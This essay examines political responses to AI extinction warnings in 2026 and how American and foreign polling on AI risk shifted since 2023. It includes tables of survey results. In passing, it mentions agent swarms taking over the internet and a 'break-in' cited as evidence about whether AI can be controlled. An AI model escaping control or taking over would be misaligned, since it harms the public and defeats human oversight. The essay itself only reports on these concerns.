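After Coxon's resignation, Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator from Texas, told the television programme *The View* that AI posed a "catastrophic risk". He said he had read the whole thread, and that it had reminded him of asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity. Musk said 10–20%, and Cruz's reaction was "holy crap", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

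Cruz recalled a number he had heard from someone he knew, though such numbers are little more than guesses. He and Sanders were both alarmed but were working on separate legislation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted a third measure, a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Bill".

### The "Hoax Buster"

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

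The same day, Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, Financial Express (2026) reported. Amodei had written about a swarm of software agents taking over the internet, but Trump was responding to a robot takeover from a film.

Calling the warnings a "hoax" goes further than calling them a "fantasy", because it implies that somebody invented them. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in his election. His adviser David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the election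 season.

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance said he found it "a bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI* (2023), Senator Dick Durbin had noticed the same oddity at the 2023 hearing.

Trump's question counts against the idea of a hoax. If strong regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders have little reason to ask for it unless they believe in the danger. The question also contradicts the usual charge of regulatory capture, so a critic can't consistently make both arguments.

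He was also inconsistent about the danger. In the same posts, he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that an AI company can do something bad enough for the government to prevent.

### From hoax to accord

Fifteen days later, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, independent outside auditors, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

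Trump remained enthusiastic about AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" a technology he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution. According to the fuller version published by NEPM, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

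The promise of outside auditors resembles the first of Amodei's three proposals, but the document Trump signed omits the second, a limit on the pace of progress. We would expect this from a president who wanted to calm the public without slowing the industry. The meeting's stated purpose was to address Americans' fears, and Trump could sign the document without changing his mind about extinction.

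The document's title, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", makes it sound more dramatic than it is. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. He has also told government agencies to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the name catches on, it will make campaigning for a ban on superintelligence harder, because people who use a government "super intelligence" chatbot for tasks such as renewing a passport may think the ban would take it away.

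On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

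In two months Trump went from denying the danger to saying someone should manage it, while his opposition to strong laws hardly changed. Critics in Congress were not satisfied. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence and said action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, *Newsweek* reported.

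### Could a better analogy help?

Politicians and their advisers have had four main reasons for setting the warning aside, and each disputes something different.

| Reason | Example | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Trump's robots that "will not be taking over" | That the danger is real enough to discuss |
| Distrust of motive | Sacks's "psyop" | That the people giving the warning mean it |
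| Rivalry with China | Trump's claim that only China is happy | That slowing down would make Americans safer |
| Present harms | Blumenthal's "nightmare" about jobs | That extinction deserves attention first |

Politicians have the best chance of avoiding ridicule when they use an analogy, because it can make listeners think of something ordinary instead of a film. García Martínez uses the examples of bridges, medicines and aircraft. Engineers have to show, not just guess, that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. Casar made a similar point when he said that the most advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

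These comparisons also change the question from whether AI will kill everyone to whether its makers have shown that it is safe. But the listener still has to believe that AI, like a bridge, could be dangerous enough to need such proof. The staffer who knew ChatGPT only for its chicken recipes would probably need a demonstration rather than a comparison. Astronomers also overcame the giggle factor mainly with evidence.

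Distrust of a speaker's motives is much harder to answer with a comparison, because a comparison only describes AI. García Martínez replies by naming people without a company to promote, such as Hinton, and employees who gave up shares to speak. A historical example could answer Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. In the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported a treaty limiting the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although it was their largest producer. But DuPont was also developing substitutes to sell, so a cynic could use the same example to argue that companies support regulation out of self-interest.

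The argument about China is partly about whether anyone will be able to control superhuman AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants guardrails but also wants to be sure that "we don't lose our edge in the global competition on this with China", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. He has a good reason to want America to win if the winner will control the AI. Tegmark assumes that nobody will control it when he jokes about making the asteroid hit America first.

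Comparisons with nuclear weapons might make the rivalry with China worse. In the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley compared AI's destructive potential with that of the atomic bomb, according to the Brennan Center. A country that expects its rival to build a bomb usually wants one too. At least one person who briefs congressional staff avoids talking about arms races because doing so has made some staffers more eager to outcompete China. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to avoid accidental war might be a better nuclear example. Both governments wanted it, and neither gave up any weapons. It is a good precedent for sharing information about dangerous AI systems, but a weak one for slowing AI development, which would require the leading country to give up some of its advantage.

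Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails when Trump made his posts, so China is doing more than encouraging the Americans who want limits. Chinese leaders may be sincere, or they may hope that only their rivals will slow down. An agreement with inspections would help show which is true.

Social media is the most promising comparison for politicians who put present harms first, and they already use it. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that he wanted to avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with social media, and García Martínez found that the same example helped some British lawmakers see why they should plan ahead. The comparison starts from harms that people have seen, and it shows why waiting can be dangerous. But it can also lead to the kind of defeatism shown by the lawmakers who brought up the suicide videos, and it doesn't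 suggest that a mistake with AI could be permanent.

When people say there are more immediate problems, ControlAI also suggests replying that the heads of AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years. This persuades only listeners who trust those executives' forecasts. Politicians who need less persuading about timing may still be too busy to act, and a short draft bill, which Akash's staffers kept asking for, is likely to be more useful to them than a comparison.

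## How has public belief changed since 2023, and what changed it?

In a poll of 2,064 Americans by Public First for *Politico*, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Polling began on 13 September 2026, the day before Trump called the danger a hoax. The figures from 2023 were lower, which might suggest that the warnings have steadily persuaded people.

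But the pollsters asked different questions. When one company repeated the same question, concern about extinction fell after 2023 and had only returned to its starting level by spring 2026. By September 2026, liberals were far more worried than they had been in 2023, and conservatives were not. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI is rare.

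### Where opinion stood in 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans on the CAIS statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release, and 59% agreed with it. Respondents could agree without thinking extinction was likely. In an earlier Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 Americans, conducted that April, only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

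The same month, a much higher share, 44%, told the polling company YouGov that extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. YouGov set no time limit, so its figure could include people who expected extinction in 300 years.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their beliefs for fear of seeming unhinged. It asked respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. A few people may have been keeping quiet, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were, but there was little sign that many people were hiding their beliefs.

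### The same question for three years

The best series comes from a question YouGov first asked in April 2023, about how concerned people were that AI might wipe out the human race. The table combines YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) with a second YouGov reading from November 2023, one from late 2024 reported by MarketingProfs, and later ones from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). A dash means no figure.

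| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so two such polls have to differ by five or six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 36% is well over that threshold, while the rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 only just reaches it, though the 2026 figure makes the rise more believable.

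People can interpret the same question differently depending on where it appears in a survey. The question about extinction came third in a three-question poll in April 2023. In 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire, after people had considered deepfakes, job losses and conscious machines. This might have made them more worried about AI, or made extinction seem remote compared with the other problems.

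The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, respondents may be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. The ambiguity matters less for the trend than for the level of concern, because it was present each time the question was asked.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, gives figures for the same concern by ideology, but no national total. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, which is a guess, their rise alone would add nearly six points to the national total. YouGov questioned different people each time, so some of the rise could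 also come from changes in who calls themselves liberal.

### Four polls in September 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes YouGov's survey for the broadcaster, and The Straits Times reported the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Quinnipiac University Poll came out at the end of the month.

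| Poll | Date | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's present effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
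| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | – | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's total of 73% is ten points higher than Politico's 63%, but this doesn't show that worry grew during the month, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to accept because a threat may never be realized. Someone who considers extinction unlikely but terrible could also be "somewhat concerned" without seeing a moderate risk.

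The totals also depend on which answers a journalist adds together. Politico's figure drops from 63% to 37% without the people who chose "moderate", and Quinnipiac's drops from 73% to 38% without those who were only "somewhat" concerned. A newspaper could accurately report either that over a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, or that about two-thirds to three-quarters take it at least fairly seriously.

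The Quinnipiac and CBS polls also show how the form of a question changes the answer. Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS asked about the two dangers separately and found that most people worried about both, though more worried about misuse. Quinnipiac's 33% is a poor measure of how many people fear autonomous AI because it leaves out those who fear it but fear misuse more.

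Given the preference for misuse, the 73% is weak evidence that people have accepted the reasoning behind the warnings. A respondent who believes that AI threatens human survival may be imagining a terrorist with a chatbot, and may never have heard the argument about misaligned goals.

An "unsure" option also affects the results. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 18% were unsure, while about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving those people out raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%, which narrows the 28-point gap by about eight points. The rest could come from the wording, the nearly six months between the polls, or differences in how the companies found and questioned people.

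Other apparent changes come from new survey questions. *Gazzetta*, a Greek news site, reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time in the April 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey (Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*). That edition was also the first to include questions specifically about AI, so nobody knows where those fears would have ranked before.

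### Agreeing that a risk exists and putting it first

Far fewer people name AI as an extinction threat when they have to choose from a list. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. In a YouGov poll two months earlier, 43% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

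These answers are consistent, because a person can be concerned about five possible disasters but this question allowed only three choices. Ranking questions show people's priorities, so they can't be used to count everyone who would acknowledge a danger if asked about it alone. In April 2023, YouGov had already found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

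AI ranks lower still as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and also named AI. Most of the people who named AI were therefore probably thinking about something else, such as jobs.

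The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes further than the figures support. A voter may care about extinction but think their vote can't affect it, or may need help with this month's rent. Jain expects the danger to stay theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, which hurt Republicans politically only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

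Belief may also matter less for legislation than campaigners assume. In the first round of Engagious's message tests, people supported all six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Liberals and conservatives

The party gap depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares several American polls, including a 2023 YouGov survey of voters reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), an early 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, and a poll for *The Economist* reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

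| Date | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | Democrats 75% | Republicans 78% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
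| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

In 2023, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about AI. Republicans chose AI as a cause of extinction slightly more often in 2025, but Democrats had used many of their choices on climate change, which 56% of them picked, compared with 12% of Republicans. Since then, Democrats have usually been more worried, by 9 to 24 points.

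Another poll from early 2026 found the opposite pattern. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, including 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters. Conservatives may see AI control as a threat to freedom, or Democrats may object more to the companies than to the machines, but both explanations are guesses. The poll also offered no "somewhat concerned" answer, so mildly worried people had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned.

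The most puzzling disagreement is between two YouGov polls from the same week. CBS reported that views did not closely follow partisanship in its poll, conducted from 16 to 18 September. *The Economist*'s poll, which began on 18 September, found the 24-point gap in the table. Perhaps both parties worry about AI but Democrats are more willing to call its risks "very" serious. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of both Harris and Trump voters in *Politico*'s poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters called the risk "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

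### What could have changed people's minds?

Several events came between YouGov's spring poll and the September polls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which neither company noticed at first. Employees of the AI companies then asked for ways to slow down. Within two weeks in early September, Sanders proposed his ban, Coxon resigned, Hubinger backed him, Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump dismissed the idea. A poll taken afterwards measures the combined effect of these events on people who had heard of several of them.

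**Insiders' warnings.** In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In a Public First poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

YouGov's earlier results are a reason for caution. Insiders had also backed the CAIS statement in May 2023, yet YouGov's figure was three points lower that November and ten points lower by the end of 2024. The statement could have caused a brief rise that YouGov missed, which would fit the experiments where a message's effect fades. The effect of the 2026 warnings might last longer because they came with a resignation and a real break-in.

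**The July incidents.** The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel of Americans in February and March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, so opinion was not already getting worse just before the news. The comparison is stronger because most of the same people answered both surveys (1,241 did). The panel could also detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

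Afterwards, the share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was affecting society badly rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do them more harm than good. The incidents may have increased fear of extinction without much changing people's general opinion of AI, since a break-in is evidence about whether AI can be controlled rather than whether chatbots are useful. But nobody asked the YouGov question just before and just after the disclosure.

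Some of the change came before the break-in. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Concern about extinction also recovered between December 2024 and June 2025, a year before the break-in. People seem to have been turning against AI in general, and the fear of extinction may have risen along with their other worries about it.

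**Rising capability.** AI improved throughout these three years, but concern fell during the first half, so capability alone can't explain the changes in concern. Many people may not have noticed the improvement. In spring 2026, 34% told YouGov that AI was better than professionals at creating software, and only 37% expected it to be better a decade later. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. People who expect so little progress probably didn't become alarmed by extrapolating a trend, although a single striking demonstration could still affect them.

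People who use AI often are more positive about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid it. But in late 2024, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be concerned about extinction (49%) than Americans overall (36%).

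Very conservative Americans are also more likely than very liberal ones to use AI regularly, by 28% to 18% (YouGov, 2026). This difference could explain only a little of the ideological gap in concern. If regular use lowered concern by 25 points, about the difference in Annenberg's survey, ten points more regular users would lower conservatives' average by 2.5 points, compared with a gap of 17 points in September.

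**Party cues.** Many people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. This would explain why liberals and conservatives moved apart, which the incidents alone don't easily explain because both groups could read about them. Trump's "hoax" posts can't have started the divergence, because Democrats were already nine points more worried about technology ending humanity in early 2026. Earlier cues are a more likely cause, because his administration had been promoting AI since 2025.

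Democrats also became more hostile to AI for other reasons. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from about half in 2025. People who already dislike AI and its owners may find it easier to believe that AI will kill everyone.

The cues were not entirely partisan, since Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on AI that September. The figure for conservatives could also have stayed steady because the incidents made them more worried while Trump made them less so. The effect of insiders' warnings may also have depended on party, since Engagious found that the executives' warnings persuaded liberals more than conservatives.

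Politics best explains which people changed their minds, and the events of the summer may partly explain when they did. The size of each effect is unknown because every American lived through the same summer, leaving no control group.

### Other countries

Concern about AI can evidently rise quickly without American party politics, as it did in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the top threats to human survival, after six years of tracking. But ChatGPT had recently become popular and the CAIS statement was in the news, so the British figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings either. In September 2026 YouGov again found Britons growing more worried about AI's impact (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

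AI ranks low elsewhere too. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of extinction, 9% to 16% chose AI, depending on the country, and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

In a survey of 1,800 people in Russia from 3 to 6 November 2026, 59% thought fears that AI could escape human control were definitely or probably justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated (Komsomolskaya Pravda, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 2026). The question was about losing control of AI, not about extinction. Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified (68% of those over 60, against 49% of those under 30). In the American survey of April 2023, older people were less likely to expect extinction.

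### Is "science fiction" still the usual reaction?

Most Americans no longer dismiss the danger when pollsters ask about it, if they ever did. Even in April 2023, more people were concerned about AI ending the human race (46%) than unconcerned (40%). In September 2026, 26% called the warnings marketing, which is a different reason for rejecting them than believing they are science fiction.

In August 2025, YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of extinction. About as many chose AI (16%) as chose a volcano or tsunami (15%), even though YouGov had put the word "robots" before "AI". Far fewer chose the two causes that belong to science fiction, an alien invasion (2%) and a zombie apocalypse (3%).

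These answers can't measure how real the danger feels. A person can say "moderate risk" to a pollster without committing to anything, and while still imagining the event as a film. Although 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, only 6% had put AI among their top two political issues that June.
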